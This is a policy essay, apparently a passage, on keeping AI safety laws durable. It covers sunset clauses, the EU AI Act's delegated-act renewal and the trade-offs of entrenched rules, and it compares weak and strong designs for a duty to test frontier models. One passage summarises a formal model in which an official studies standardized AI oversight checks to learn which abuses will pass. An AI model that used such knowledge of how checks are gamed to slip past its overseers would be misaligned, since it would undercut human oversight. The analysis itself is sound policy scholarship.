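When a law has an expiry date, opponents can end it without winning a vote to repeal it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Renewal can also stall over objections to something other than the law itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire in 2025. In June 2026 Congress still had not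 agreed on a long-term renewal, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call.

Sunset clauses are especially unsuitable for rules against rare disasters. A three-year term would end within the law's first decade, when repeal is most likely. Welsh officials want at least three years of data to judge a speed limit, even though collisions happen every day. When legislators reviewed a rule against AI catastrophes after three years, probably none would have happened, with or without the rule.

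The EU AI Act applies a weaker form of sunset clause to the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Under Article 97, the power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and the Commission must report on its use at least nine months before that period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Legislators therefore have a fixed time to evaluate the power, but it does not lapse if they deadlock.

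A core safety duty is better off with this kind of automatic renewal. A true sunset clause makes more sense for a provision that would be dangerous if it outlived its purpose, such as an emergency power to shut down models or an override of state laws. If Congress could not agree to renew the override, the states would regain the power to regulate.

### The objection to durable rules

Making a law hard to undo has drawbacks. Voters expect a new legislature to be able to change course, and the first rules for a new technology are often wrong. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and had to replace it in 1852 and again in 1871, a history that *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats as a series of failures to prevent harm. The 1974 ban on seat belt buzzers limited regulators for 38 years. Either mistake would have lasted longer if Congress had found a way to protect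 it from amendment.

A durable law also passes its powers to governments that its authors would not have trusted with them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, offers a formal model of this danger in governments that use AI to make administrative decisions:

1. Lawmakers set up safeguards, such as access controls and courts that can reverse decisions.
2. Officials adopt AI, along with standard checks that either pass each action or flag it for review.
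3. A new executive takes over, who may want to abuse the system.

Clear and consistent checks make blatant abuse easier to detect, but the new executive can also study them from inside the government and learn which abuses will pass. In the model, once the checks deter blatant violations, making them even more standardized and easier to audit can increase the total risk.

Peterson's result is theoretical and concerns governments' own use of AI, but a similar worry applies to the regulation of developers. An agency with the power to block unsafe models could also use it against a company that had offended the president. If it knew exactly which test results justified a ban, it could look for a test that the company's model would fail.

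Supporters of durable rules can reply that only the core duty should be hard to change, which answers much of the worry about mistakes. A duty to test the most capable models for catastrophic dangers and report the results could remain sensible for decades while the thresholds and methods changed. An ordinary statute also does not bind later voters completely, since they can elect a Congress that repeals it. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes repeal harder, but the law's supporters had to meet the same rule to pass it.

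The reply works less well against misuse. Officials could abuse a power to block releases much more easily than a duty to test and publish, and making that power hard to amend would also make the abuse harder to stop. Supporters will also be tempted to call every provision they like part of the core. They could ask whether they would still want a provision to be hard to change if their opponents ran the agency.

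### A worked example

Suppose a government wants developers to test frontier models for catastrophic dangers before release. It could design the duty in either of these ways:

| Feature | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order | Statute passed with votes from both parties |
| Threshold | Fixed at 10^26 operations | Adjustable in both directions, up to a ceiling in the statute |
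| Testers | One government office | Several licensed evaluators, paid by developers |
| Results | Confidential | Published summaries and a yearly count of faults found and fixed |
| Disputed results | No procedure | A second evaluator; only a court can block a release |
| Enforcement | One federal department | A federal agency and state attorneys general |
| Review | None | Every two years, with no expiry date |

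The weak design resembles the 2023 order, with some features of the 2026 one. The strong design draws on SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act. The percentages below are the author's rough guesses at the chance that the duty would still be in force and enforced after each shock. No study supports them directly, and because the shocks overlap, the percentages should not be multiplied together.

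| Shock | Weak design (author's judgement) | Strong design (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of a hostile president | 5% | 60% |
| A failed or disputed evaluation, two years later | 40% | 80% |
| Ten years without a visible disaster | 10% | 50% |

A hostile president could end the weak design in a day, as Trump did with the 2023 order. Repealing the strong design would require an act of Congress, but the president could still appoint an agency head who disliked the law and would stop bringing cases, and could ask Congress to cut the agency's budget. Testing could continue because developers would pay for it, and state attorneys general could sue companies that stopped. In the author's judgement, the duty would probably survive in a weakened form. The 60 per cent estimate allows for state officials also declining to enforce it, as Colorado's attorney general did with his state's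 AI law. Because developers would pay for the testing, evaluators might also go easy on them.

Some evaluations will almost certainly be disputed. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and the tests wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe models as dangerous. If nearly all the models are safe and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Tests will also miss some dangers.

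Under the weak design, the office that chose the test would also run it, in secret, so a single bad result could discredit the scheme. The strong design would let a second evaluator repeat the test, and an evaluator that made a serious mistake could lose its licence. Critics could then blame the evaluator instead of the law. The author expects this to work for an isolated error, but not if every evaluator used the same faulty method.

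A decade without a disaster would pose a problem for either design, because it would give little evidence of whether the rule had worked. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from 82 per cent (0.98^10) to 90 per cent (0.99^10).

The weak design would probably not last a decade, because there would be at least two presidential elections in that time and any new president could revoke it. Its fixed threshold would also be badly out of date by then. The strong design would have produced ten published yearly counts of faults that developers fixed before release, and its evaluators would have a commercial interest in defending it. At the rates found for federal spending programmes, 60 to 67 per cent of such rules would last a decade without ending or changing in an important way. The author's guess for the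 strong design is lower because the people protected by a testing rule would not know that it protects them. If the yearly counts showed that tests had found almost nothing dangerous in ten years, legislators would have good reason to narrow the duty, and keeping it in full would be a mistake.

The strong design is also much harder to enact because it needs an act of Congress. A president could sign the weak one, an executive order, within weeks. Congress produced a House draft, a House bill and a Senate draft between June and September 2026 but had passed none of them by December. Supporters may reasonably start with an order if they begin work on its replacement at once. The Commerce Department had still not finished its reporting regulation when Trump revoked the 2023 order.
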